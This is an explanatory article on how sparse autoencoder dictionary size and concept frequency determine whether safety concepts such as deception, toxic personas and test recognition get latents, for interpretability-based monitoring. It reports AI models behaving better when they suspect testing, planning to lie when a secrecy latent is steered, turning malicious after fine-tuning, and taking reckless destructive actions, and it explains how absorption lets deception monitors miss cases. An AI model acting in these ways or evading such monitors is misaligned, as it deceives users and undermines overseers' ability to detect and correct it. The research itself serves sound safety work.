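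This gets worse when a builder chooses the dictionary size and training length that give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. In Templeton and colleagues' tests, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster with computation than the best number of training steps. A builder who follows that trend gives each latent fewer examples as the dictionary grows.

### Whose training text matters

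The rule depends on how often a concept appears in training text, but the Claude study cannot show whether the dictionary's or the language model's training text matters. A concept may lack a latent because it is rare in the dictionary's training text, or because it is so rare in the language model's that the model never formed a clear feature for it. The two texts were very similar in this study, and Templeton and colleagues say they cannot separate the two effects.

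*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studied how language models represent 25 kinds of factual relation, such as the one between a musician and their instrument. For each relation, it tested whether a single linear transformation (a matrix multiplication plus a fixed offset) could turn the model's internal vector for the subject, such as Miles Davis, into its vector for the object, such as the trumpet. It also counted how often subjects and objects appeared together in the training text.

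A reliable transformation for a relation tended to appear once the relation's pairs had occurred together in the training data about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. Merullo and colleagues had checkpoints from throughout training for the OLMo models, and in those models it made no difference whether the occurrences came early or late.

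OLMo-7B trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so 1,000 occurrences is one per 2 billion tokens. A concept at the threshold of the largest Claude dictionary would occur about 170,000 times in that much text. The comparison is loose, because a relation between two terms is not a single concept and Claude's training text is different. Still, it suggests that language models can form linear representations of things far rarer than the concepts current dictionaries capture. If a dictionary has no latent for one of these rarer concepts, its size or training text is a more likely reason than the model failing to represent the concept.

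*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey of the field, also treats the dictionary's training data as a separate cause of failure. It warns that one dictionary design can appear better than another only because its training data contained more of the relevant concepts. If the training data is the limiting factor, a builder can add text that contains a concept to make it more frequent, without retraining the language model.

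### Errors in counting a concept

An error in the estimated frequency causes a proportional error in the dictionary size, so a concept ten times rarer than estimated needs ten times as many alive latents. Even for nouns, the frequencies in the Claude study are approximate. Templeton and colleagues searched for each word with a space on either side. This overcounts an element such as lead, because "lead" is also a verb, and misses words followed by a comma or full stop, names in other languages, and passages that describe something without naming it.

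Latents often fire on occurrences of a concept that a word search misses. The Golden Gate Bridge latent fires on text about the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and many country latents fire on descriptions of the country as well as its name. A concept's true frequency may therefore be several times its word count, but the rule applies to the word count. Suppose a concept occurs once in a billion tokens and a word search finds only a third of its occurrences. Its word count is then one in 3 billion, and the rule gives an estimate of 3 billion alive latents instead of 1 billion.

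Estimating how often an abstract concept occurs requires people or models to label samples of text, and the sample has to be very large if the concept is rare. Searching for a word doesn't work. The word "deception", for example, is common in news stories and novels but rarely appears when someone is deceiving someone else.

It is also unclear what counts as one occurrence. A noun usually spans one or a few tokens, whereas a deceptive conversation may span hundreds. If such conversations begin once in a billion tokens and the relevant feature stays active for 100 tokens each time, its frequency per token is 1 in 10 million. By that count, the required number of alive latents falls from a billion to about 10 million. But 100 neighbouring tokens from one conversation are much less varied than 100 from different conversations, so they may contribute less to training. The study of nouns does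 not show which count predicts whether the concept gets a latent.

Nouns may also be easier to learn than other concepts. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) examined a dictionary for one layer of GPT-2 small and found that 76% of its latents fired on single tokens without any context. A minority of latents responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these latents showed more interesting semantic behaviour. Most safety concepts probably need latents like these, since deception and flattery depend more on the surrounding conversation than on any particular phrase. The four categories in the Claude study provide no evidence that the same threshold applies to safety concepts. A model may also represent an abstract concept more weakly than a familiar noun, and the concept would then have to be more frequent to get a latent.

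### Concepts spread over several latents

The rule estimates the dictionary size at which a concept gets its own latent. A smaller dictionary may be enough to detect the concept if related latents together identify it, as in the New York City example, and if the user can work out which ones to combine.

Such combinations seem to be common. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found groups of latents in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B that fire together and jointly represent something interpretable, especially in small dictionaries. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports a similar result for image models. On annotated bird photographs, groups of latents matched attributes such as colour better than the best single latent did, in all four dictionary designs tested. Very few of the birds had purple underparts, and when the researchers retrieved four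 images for the latent matched to that attribute, none of them showed it. They attribute the failure to the lack of training examples.

The opposite can also happen, when one concept takes up many latents and leaves fewer for the rest. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* simulates an unfavourable case in which the most common feature varies continuously and keeps attracting latents. In that case, a dictionary of 100 million latents finds only 3 million features. If a real dictionary behaved this way, estimating the threshold as one over the number of alive latents would give a value far too low. The Claude dictionaries show no sign of this up to 12 million alive latents, because their thresholds kept falling in step with the rise in alive latents.

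### Evidence from other models

Studies of other models have generally found that larger dictionaries capture less common features, but the ones described here do not test whether the threshold equals one over the number of alive latents. The closest to a replication is *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026). They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. For each concept in labelled sets of cities and biological species, they picked the best-matching latent and scored it on separate examples. Average scores generally rose with dictionary size and were highest in the two largest dictionaries, with about 65,000 and 131,000 latents. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, and more common features were more likely to have one.

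Peng and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, a dictionary with *m* latents recovers every feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features beyond the *m* most common. This condition is much more demanding than the rule from the Claude study, because it compares a single feature's frequency with that of the entire tail.

If the *i*-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^α, with α greater than 1, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows at least as fast as *m*^(1 − 1/α). With α = 2, this is the square root of *m*, so a dictionary with a million latents is guaranteed to recover only about a thousand features, up to a constant factor. As α approaches 1, the value in Zipf's law, the guaranteed number barely grows with *m*. In simulations, dictionaries recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.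 The theorem therefore supports the ordering by frequency but gives little information about where the threshold lies.

A simple frequency rule also fits some data poorly. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched 3.9 million latents from open dictionaries for six language models to find those that respond to only one word and its variants. About two-thirds of these single-word latents were for mid-frequency words, ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th in the vocabulary. Cho and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the latents were distributed in proportion to word frequency.

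A threshold would explain the shortage of latents for rare words, since these dictionaries have only 16,384 to 32,768 latents per layer. The shortage for very common words may have a different cause. A word like "the" occurs often enough to get many latents, each for a different context, so no single latent would respond to every occurrence. The Claude search would miss this effect because it accepts latents that cover only a subset of a concept.

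Tests of the rule also need to account for chance matches, which become more likely as a dictionary grows. In the study of bird photographs, match scores rose steadily even for untrained dictionaries as their size increased from 128 to 4,096 latents. The Claude search is less prone to chance matches because the rater sees five explanations regardless of dictionary size. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) avoids them by inserting latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some of these latents improve the smaller dictionary's performance, which indicates that they carry information it lacked.

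Before training a large dictionary, a builder can check the rule on their own model by training several small ones, running the five-latent search on a few hundred nouns, and comparing each dictionary's threshold with its number of alive latents, *A*. Gemma Scope includes dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million latents, so under the rule their thresholds should fall from about 1 in 16,000 tokens to 1 in a million, if few latents are dead. If the thresholds are consistently near, say, 3/*A* rather than 1/*A*, the builder can keep the rule and triple its estimates.

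## Checking whether safety-critical concepts are rare

Many safety concepts are common in ordinary text. Dictionaries with one or two million latents already contain latents for betrayal, flattery, plots to take over the world and toxic characters. Rarity is a bigger problem for narrow technical concepts, such as a particular nerve agent, and for states of the model itself, such as recognising that it is being tested. Rarity also depends on which text one counts, because a concept can be common on the web but rare in a model's conversations with users.

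### Three frequencies for one concept

A concept's frequency can refer to any of three bodies of text:

- **Pretraining text** is the mass of web pages, books and code from which the language model first learns. Frequency here affects whether the model forms a feature for the concept.
- **The dictionary's training activations** come from the text that the builder runs through the model to train the dictionary. Frequency here affects whether the dictionary forms a latent. The chance is about even for a concept that occurs once in as many tokens as the dictionary has alive latents.
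- **Deployment** is the text that the model reads and writes in use. Frequency here affects how many real cases a monitor can find and how many false alarms come with them. If a model deceives its user on one token in a billion, and a latent fires wrongly on one token in a million, each real case comes with about 1,000 false alarms.

A behaviour can be rare in deployment even though the latent behind it is common. In *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), a collection of open dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen models, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model switched unexpectedly into Chinese in just under 1% of its responses. The input to a latent for Chinese text rose over the tokens before the switch, and subtracting that latent's direction made switches less frequent. Chinese is common in pretraining text, so a small dictionary is enough to detect this rare failure. The Qwen Team also found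 latents that fire when a model gets stuck repeating itself, but these also fire on harmless repetition, such as when a user asks the model to repeat a question.

A concept can be common in deployment but absent from a dictionary's training data. Conversations in Claude's chat format make up nearly all of its deployment as an assistant, but the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries were trained on none. Templeton and colleagues still found a latent in the smallest dictionary that fires reliably on such conversations. In web text, it fires on interviews and other dialogue, which were apparently similar enough to chats to produce a latent that fires on both. When the researchers forced this latent to a negative value, Claude described itself as a person instead of an AI.

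### Broad, technical and self-related concepts

Safety concepts differ in which of the three frequencies is low. This table gives rough expectations, not measurements, for a dictionary trained on web text.

| Kind of concept | Examples | Pretraining text | Dictionary's training activations | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Lying, betrayal, flattery, stories of AI takeover | Common | Common | Common in fiction and everyday advice |
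| Narrow technical | A named nerve agent, a particular software exploit | Rare | Rare | Rare, and concentrated among a few users |
| The model's own situation | Recognising a test, pursuing a trained-in hidden goal | Almost absent | Almost absent | Varies greatly with the setting |

Whether a concept is broad or technical depends on how narrowly one defines it. "Biological weapons" is broad and appears in news, history and fiction, while "modifying a virus so that it spreads more easily" is much narrower. A safety team should therefore write down exactly what it wants to detect before asking whether it is rare.

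Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* shows how much the frequency of a self-related concept can vary. In more than 80% of 100 artificial scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving, the model said it thought it was being tested. It did so in all 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but in only 10% of those about financial crime. This suspicion would presumably be much rarer when a user asks for a recipe.

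### Placing a concept on the scale

For a named agent or exploit, a word search gives a first estimate. For an abstract concept such as flattery, the labelling takes four steps:

1. Write a definition that two people would apply in the same way.
2. Draw random passages from whichever of the three bodies of text matters.
3. Have a language model label each passage, and have people check the passages it flags.
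4. In the confirmed passages, count the tokens on which the concept is present.

If a share *s* of passages contains the concept, each passage has *L* tokens, and the concept is present on *t* of them on average, then:

frequency per token = *s* × *t* / *L*

For example, suppose that 1 in 2,000 passages contains flattery, and that each passage is 1,000 tokens long, with the flattery taking up 200 of them. Counting every flattering token gives a frequency of 1 in 10,000 tokens, while counting each flattering passage as a single occurrence gives 1 in 2 million. Either count could be the relevant one, so the builder should work out both. In this example, they suggest that a dictionary needs somewhere between 10,000 and 2 million alive latents to have an even chance of containing one for flattery.

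A rough estimate of the concept's frequency is enough to choose between dictionaries that differ in size by a factor of four or eight. If occurrences are independent, finding *n* of them gives a typical relative error of about 1/√*n*, so ten are enough, with an error of about a third. Finding none still gives an upper bound on the frequency. If none of 20,000 random passages contains the concept, then with 95% confidence it occurs in fewer than about 1 in 6,700 passages.

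Labelling errors matter more as concepts get rarer. Suppose a concept occurs in 1 in 100,000 passages and the labelling model wrongly flags 1 in 1,000. About 99% of the flagged passages will be mistakes, and without human checking the concept will look about 100 times more common than it is. Random sampling also requires labelling a very large number of passages to find a few examples. A method that needs less labelling is to run a crude filter over a large body of text, label everything it selects, and label a random sample of the rest to estimate how much the filter missed.

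### Safety latents in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

In an appendix, Templeton and colleagues list about 90 latents that could matter for safety, including some for bias and politics. Twenty-two come from the dictionary with 1 million latents and the rest from the one with 34 million. The table gives examples from the appendix and the main text.

| Subject | In the smallest dictionary | In the largest dictionary |
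|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Discussion of biological weapons or warfare | Engineering viruses to spread more easily; smallpox |
| Seizing power | Villainous plots to take over the world | Expressions of desire to seize power |
| Deception | Seeming benign but being dangerous underneath | Lying about what one has done; biding one's time |
| Computer security | Unsafe code; phishing attacks | Backdoors in code |
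| Dangerous AI | Self-aware AI that escapes human control | AI that disregards human values in pursuit of a goal |

Under the threshold rule, a concept with a latent in the smallest dictionary probably occurs at least about once per million tokens. Existing dictionaries can therefore easily capture broad safety concepts, as the diversity of pretraining text would suggest.

The study's main example of a biological weapons latent comes from the largest dictionary, but the appendix lists one in the smallest dictionary too, so the concept is not too rare for small dictionaries to capture. The largest dictionary adds latents for narrower subjects, such as the use of biological weapons by terrorists and the accidental release of dangerous agents. A small dictionary may therefore be enough to detect that a conversation concerns biological weapons, while distinguishing a history essay from instructions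 for modifying a virus may require a much larger one.

These lists show that certain latents exist, but not what share of safety concepts the dictionaries capture. The researchers usually searched with one or a few prompts on a topic and reported latents that looked relevant, so a concept missing from the lists may still have a latent. For example, all 11 latents that the appendix groups under the dangers of AI come from the largest dictionary, but the main text reports another in the smallest. The study also doesn't report how many safety concepts the searches failed to find.

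The appendix also gives reason for caution about self-related concepts, because none of the five latents it lists under "situational awareness" is specifically about a model recognising its own situation. In AI safety, the term usually means a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, but these latents concern things like spying on someone, sudden unease and hidden meanings. All five come from the smallest dictionary.

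Smaller dictionaries also have latents for some broad concepts. *Qwen-Scope* uses dictionaries of about 32,000 and 65,000 latents per layer to classify toxic text. The method picks the latents that fire more often on toxic examples than on clean ones, and flags a text if any of them fires. With a tenth of the labelled toxic examples, it kept about 99% of its performance. Latents chosen using English text also worked well in Russian and French, but less well in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. A dictionary that contains a concept in English may therefore miss it in other languages.

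### Persona latents behind emergent misalignment

Latents learned from pretraining text can also help explain misbehaviour that appears only after further training. **Emergent misalignment** occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model malicious in unrelated situations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied this in OpenAI's GPT-4o using a TopK dictionary with 2.1 million latents, 64 of which are active on each token. They trained the dictionary on the middle layer of the base model, the version before any chat training, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. A concept that occurs once in 2.1 million tokens would appear about 65,000 times in that much text.

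The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They then looked for the latents responsible for its broader misbehaviour:

1. They measured each latent's average activation on 44 test prompts, before and after fine-tuning.
2. They kept the 1,000 latents whose activation had risen most.
3. They added each latent's direction to the original model's activations and checked whether its answers became malicious.
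4. They kept the ten latents with the strongest effect, and confirmed that subtracting them made the fine-tuned models less malicious.

The most influential latent represents a "toxic persona". In web text, it fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat logs, it fires on prompts that tell a model to play a character without ethics. Several of the other latents represent sarcasm.

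Among the models the team examined, the rise in the toxic persona latent's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Activation rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, whereas misaligned answers appeared in tests only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, even though it scored 0% on the team's main misalignment test.

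This is good evidence that a medium-sized dictionary, trained only on pretraining text, can contain a latent for a dangerous disposition. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many characters during pretraining and that fine-tuning on bad data strengthens the malicious ones. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues support this explanation in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), using dictionaries for four open-weight models. Fine-tuning strengthened latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and adding a single latent to an aligned model made up to 62% of its answers misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for the likely origins of these latents, they found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. The search does not measure how common such stories are. But if the documents average 1,000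 tokens, even ten such stories would mean one per 100 million tokens, and each would contain many relevant tokens.

A word search would have given a poor estimate of how common these personas are. Many of the ten latents in the GPT-4o study stay active over long stretches of a document, and they often fire on words with no obvious connection to the concept.

A trained-in hidden goal could be much harder to find because it might offer none of the advantages Wang and colleagues had. They describe their case as relatively straightforward because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and could easily reproduce it. Their fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, so the relevant changes stood out. However, when they repeated the first two steps using the fine-tuning data instead of the test prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the 100 latents whose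 activations rose most. An auditor could find them by reading explanations of those 100, but would need some other way to tell which ones cause harm.

### Recognising a test

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, so a latent for this recognition would be valuable. Anthropic looked for one by training a dictionary on the middle layer of a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from partway through post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Some latents have index numbers above a million, so the dictionary has at least a million latents.

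The researchers compared an early version of the model with the final one on scenarios designed to tempt it to misbehave. The latents that rose most included those for fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and discussions of AI safety. None of these is specifically about being tested. A wider search found six more related latents, including one for living in a simulation or dream. The latent closest to the idea of being tested was for lessons or tests from fate or God.

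These broad latents appear to affect behaviour. In the 100 artificial scenarios, the unmodified model never took a misaligned action. Anthropic suppressed each of the ten latents separately, as well as four directions found by comparing pairs of prompts, such as a fictional scenario and a real one. Suppressing any of these reduced how often the model mentioned being tested, and suppressing some raised the rate of misaligned actions to as much as 8–9%. Suppressing ten random latents produced no misaligned actions.

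This result could mean that the model has a dedicated feature for being tested that the dictionary lacks, in which case a larger dictionary or more relevant training text could capture it. It could also mean that the model represents being tested as a combination of fakeness, fiction and AI safety, in which case no latent is missing. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a latent for fictional content would be a poor test detector by itself, because it would also fire when a user asks for help with a novel.

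The search found no deception or secrecy latents among those that had risen. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model was not trying to fool its evaluators, and warns that it does not rule out such an attempt. The comparison would also have missed strategic deception if the dictionary had no latent for it.

Anthropic's later dictionaries have latents with more directly relevant labels. *Section 4b*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a system that monitored training transcripts with latents for reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, another page of the summary, the dictionary covers a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its latents have labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "rootkit/backdoor". These labels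 are some evidence that the dictionary captures safety-relevant concepts, but a latent labelled "evaluation awareness" could respond to artificial or suspicious situations in general.

Recognising a test is also common in test transcripts. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the same summary, reports that an analysis of the model's internals found unstated representations of the possibility that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Adding such transcripts to a dictionary's training text could therefore make the concept common there, even though it is almost absent from web text.

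### Concepts missing from safety data

The Qwen Team argue in *Qwen-Scope* that ordinary safety data miss many rare kinds of unsafe behaviour. Developers use such data to teach a model which requests to refuse, and usually design them around broad categories of harm. The team looked for gaps using a dictionary of about 65,000 latents for layer 30 of Qwen3-8B:

1. They ran a sample of existing safety examples through the model and recorded which latents fired at least once.
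2. A language model read an explanation of each latent and judged whether it was relevant to safety.
3. Relevant latents that had never fired became the main targets for new examples.
4. A language model wrote requests based on each target's explanation, along with suitable responses, and the team kept only examples on which the target latent fired.

The new examples activated 99.74% of the target latents. Ordinary safety examples and randomly generated ones left many more inactive. The team then fine-tuned the model on general instructions combined with different sets of safety examples. Accuracy in the table averages the share of harmful requests the model refused and the share of harmless ones it answered.

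| Safety examples | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 existing | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 random synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 targeted synthetic | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 existing | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

The targeted examples gave nearly the same accuracy as 120,000 existing ones. They did better than the other two sets of 8,000 only because the model refused fewer harmless requests. It answered slightly more harmful requests than with either of those sets. The experiment shows that targeted examples can help a model distinguish harmful from harmless requests, but not that they make it better at refusing rare kinds of harmful request.

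It also provides little evidence that safety concepts are rare in the text used to train a dictionary. Every target concept already had a latent in a dictionary of 65,000 latents, so under the threshold rule these concepts probably occur at least about once per 65,000 tokens of that dictionary's training text. They were missing from a separate, small collection of safety examples. A concept too rare to have a latent could not become a target, so the 99.74% does not show how many safety concepts the dictionary lacks.

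### Reading about deception and deceiving

If a model represents its own deception separately from deception it reads about, the many latents for lies and betrayal would not detect it.

Templeton and colleagues offer a partial reply. They found that latents often respond both to abstract discussion of a concept and to concrete examples of it. The latent for unsafe code, for instance, fires on discussions of security vulnerabilities and on code that contains them. The latent for backdoors in code also fires on pictures of hidden cameras, although the dictionary's training data contained no images. They hope that a dictionary trained on text that includes abstract discussion of a danger will also detect specific instances of it.

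But generalising from discussions of vulnerabilities to vulnerable code is easier than generalising from stories about liars to the model's own lies, because a vulnerability is visible in the code. A model lies when it makes a statement that it represents as false, and the resulting text may look exactly like an honest mistake.

Steering experiments show that latents from ordinary text can affect the model's own honesty. When the researchers set the secrecy latent in the smallest dictionary to five times its usual maximum, Claude planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user and keep a secret. This does not show that the latent fires when the model deceives someone without intervention.

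The persona study provides stronger evidence because Wang and colleagues measured the latents in models that misbehaved without steering. The toxic persona latent was more active in those models, so it responds to more than descriptions of bad characters. But it may not respond to every kind of misbehaviour. Adding it to the original model produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while a sarcasm latent could produce factual errors. A model that deceives people while sounding helpful might activate neither latent.

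A latent can also fire when nothing is wrong. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude harmless questions about itself, such as how it was feeling, the active latents included one for AI that threatens humanity and one for people who insincerely say they are fine. The researchers point out that a model might use a latent for harmful AI when explaining that it is trained to be harmless. A monitor based on that latent would produce false positives in many harmless conversations.

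More recent evidence suggests that some information about a model's own conduct is detectable. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses in the card indicate that, while taking these actions, the model is aware that they are transgressive. This finding is closer to what a safety team needs than a latent for stories about wrongdoing, though it concerns reckless actions, not deception.

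The frequency a dictionary builder should use for deception depends on whether the model has a separate feature for its own deception. If one latent covers both reading about deception and deceiving, its frequency includes every novel and news story about lies, and a million latents may be enough. If the feature is separate, only text in which the model itself is deceiving counts, and web text may contain almost none. A builder can test this by running the candidate latent on pairs of transcripts in which the model answers the same question, once honestly and once deceptively. If the latent fires equally on both, it is probably tracking the topic of the conversation.

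## When extra latents subdivide common concepts

Doubling a dictionary may not double the number of concepts it captures, because some of the extra latents represent finer versions of concepts that already had a latent. In Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, for example, one San Francisco latent became two and then eleven as the dictionaries grew. But the two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents, and none of the nearest latents in the smallest dictionary seemed related to them. A larger dictionary therefore adds both new concepts and finer divisions of old ones, and its builder needs some idea of the proportion of each.

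### New latents and finer ones

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues measured the proportion of novel latents in larger dictionaries for GPT-2 small. They called a latent novel if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in a smaller dictionary. Otherwise, they treated it as a version of something the smaller dictionary already had. They chose 0.7 by inserting latents into the smaller dictionary one at a time. Latents below that similarity tended to reduce the reconstruction error, while latents above it tended to increase it because the same content was then added twice.

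Doubling the dictionary from 768 to 1,536 latents produced 657 novel latents, so most of the extra capacity went to new directions. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. When that phrase appears, the smaller dictionary's error rises by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger one. Inserting all the novel latents into the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. Both dictionaries are tiny, though, and many common concepts still lack a latent at that size. The share of novel latents could be quite different in a dictionary with a million latents.

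A novel direction can also represent a combination of concepts that the smaller dictionary already captured. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. Expanding the dictionary to nine latents, one for each combination, lets it describe the same shapes with only one active, which the sparsity penalty favours.

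To see how common such combinations are, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, with only 2,304 latents, on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It used about four latents to rebuild each direction and explained 55% of the variance. For example, it broke the latent for Albert Einstein down into parts for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Much of a large dictionary therefore consists of combinations of simpler parts, although 45% of the variance remains unexplained.

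The 0.7 cut-off misses some of these combinations. An equal mix of two perpendicular directions has a similarity of 0.71 with each, so it narrowly counts as old, but an equal mix of three has a similarity of 0.58 with each and counts as novel. A combined latent can still be useful to a safety team, since one for "an AI that lies" would be more specific than separate latents for AI and lying.

Splitting is weak evidence of how the model itself organises its concepts. For example, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, can split into latents for its digits, its letters and encoded ASCII text. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning splits hierarchies of concepts even when the model represents the general concept, so the model may still have a general base64 feature.

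### Absorption leaves holes in general latents

Splitting is fairly harmless if a user can find all the pieces. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent remains and still looks correct on most examples. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent in a Gemma Scope dictionary that fires on nearly all tokens starting with S but not on "short", which has its own latent.

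The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. Two separate latents rebuild the token "short" perfectly, with a penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing along the sum of the two directions also rebuilds it perfectly, but its strength is √2, the length of that sum, so the penalty is only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "short" latent that includes the "starts with S" direction, and a general "starts with S" latent that stays off for that word. In a TopK dictionary, the same arrangement frees one of the *k* active latents for something else.

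Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features and a dictionary of four latents. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four. They then made one feature occur only alongside a more general one. The general feature was present on 25% of inputs and the specific feature on 5%. The latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific feature appeared, so it missed a fifth of the inputs that contained the general feature.

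In the Gemma example, the "short" latent had also taken over the general latent's role. Its direction has only about a fifth of the general latent's similarity to a "starts with S" probe, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe's direction. Switching it off affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent did. That effect was no longer significant once the component along the probe's direction was removed.

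The same thing could happen to a general deception latent. If phishing emails have their own latent, the deception latent may not fire on them. A monitor that uses only the deception latent would then miss these emails, and inspecting the text on which that latent fires would not reveal the omission. Chanin and colleagues name deception and bias as cases where this matters, because a user needs the latent to track the behaviour completely.

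Enlarging a dictionary can therefore make an existing monitor worse. When a rare kind of deception has no latent of its own, the general deception latent may still fire on it. Once a larger dictionary gives it one, the general latent may stop firing on it. A team that moves to a larger dictionary should choose its latents again and retest them, even if the old deception latent has an obvious counterpart in the new dictionary.

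Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of open ones. It was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents per token. With more active latents, however, the first-letter latents fired on more tokens that did not start with the right letter. The researchers concluded that adjusting size and sparsity would not be enough to solve the problem.

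Peng and colleagues are more optimistic, based on their dictionaries for embedding models. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one latent for the prefix "a" fired on 88–100% of the inputs starting with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". At 2,048 latents, "ab", "ap" and "as" had their own latents, and the general "a" latent fired on only 24–39% of the inputs starting with them. In still larger dictionaries, detection of the general prefix improved again. The drop in detection disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active latents as the largest ones, which suggests that overly strict sparsity caused it.

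That could apply to language models too. Shi and colleagues cite work by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concluding that many commonly used dictionaries allow too few active latents, and so mix correlated features. But language models may behave differently from embedding models, and a general prefix is far more common than most safety concepts. The result from Shi and colleagues is a reason to try a looser sparsity setting before giving up on a general latent, though the latent may not recover.

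Nested Matryoshka dictionaries are another partial remedy. The innermost dictionary has to reconstruct the activation without the specific latents, so those latents cannot make up for what its general latents miss. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026), nesting substantially reduces splitting, absorption and the learning of combinations, but some latents remain redundant or hard to interpret.

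### How a manifold can use up latents

If a feature varies continuously, forming a feature manifold, splitting could in principle continue without limit because extra latents can keep reducing the loss. This violates the simple budgeting argument's assumption that a second latent for the same feature is useless. Michaud and colleagues demonstrate the effect with points on a circle. A dictionary can cover the circle with a few latents that each fire on a wide arc or with dozens that each fire on a narrow one, and the narrower arcs give a slightly lower loss.

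Their model of this effect rests on two power laws. The frequency of the *i*-th most common feature is proportional to *i*^−(1+α), so a larger α means that frequencies fall off faster. The loss on a feature with *n* latents is *n*^−β, so a small β means that each extra latent helps only a little, but that the improvement continues for a long time. The dictionary divides its *N* latents among the features to minimise the total loss:

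1. At the best division, moving one latent from one feature to another would not lower the loss. This makes the number of latents for feature *i* proportional to *i*^−γ, where γ = (1+α)/(1+β).
2. The rarest feature that the dictionary finds gets about one latent, and rarer ones get none.
3. If α is less than β, then γ is less than 1 and the common features take only a limited share of the latents. The number of features found grows in proportion to *N*.
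4. If β is less than α, then γ is greater than 1 and the few most common features take most of the latents. The number of features found grows only as *N*^((1+β)/(1+α)).

For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent in the last step is 0.7. Doubling the dictionary size then yields about 1.6 times as many features, and doubling the number of features found takes about 2.7 times as many latents.

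A single manifold is enough to cause this. In the simulation where 100 million latents find only 3 million features, α is 0.5 and only the most common feature is a manifold, yet about 97% of the latents go to it. A β of 0.05 reproduces these numbers. With frequencies measured relative to that of the most common feature, the 100-millionth latent on the manifold still reduces the loss by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. A latent for the 3-millionth feature reduces it by about the same amount, and latents for rarer features reduce it less.

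### Which regime real dictionaries are in

β depends on the shape of the manifold. When Michaud and colleagues trained dictionaries on hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre, the loss kept falling slowly as they added latents. β was about 0.05 for spheres in six to eight dimensions, and for some of the higher-dimensional spheres the loss had not levelled off even with 10,000 latents.

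The result changed when they let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, so that the feature was sometimes weak and sometimes strong. In both ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries, the loss then levelled off at about twice as many latents as the feature had dimensions. Latents cannot be negative, so a dictionary needs two for each dimension, one in each direction. A six-dimensional feature would take about 12 latents and leave the rest for other features. Multi-dimensional features in real models do seem to vary in strength, so Michaud and colleagues call this probably the strongest argument against runaway subdivision.

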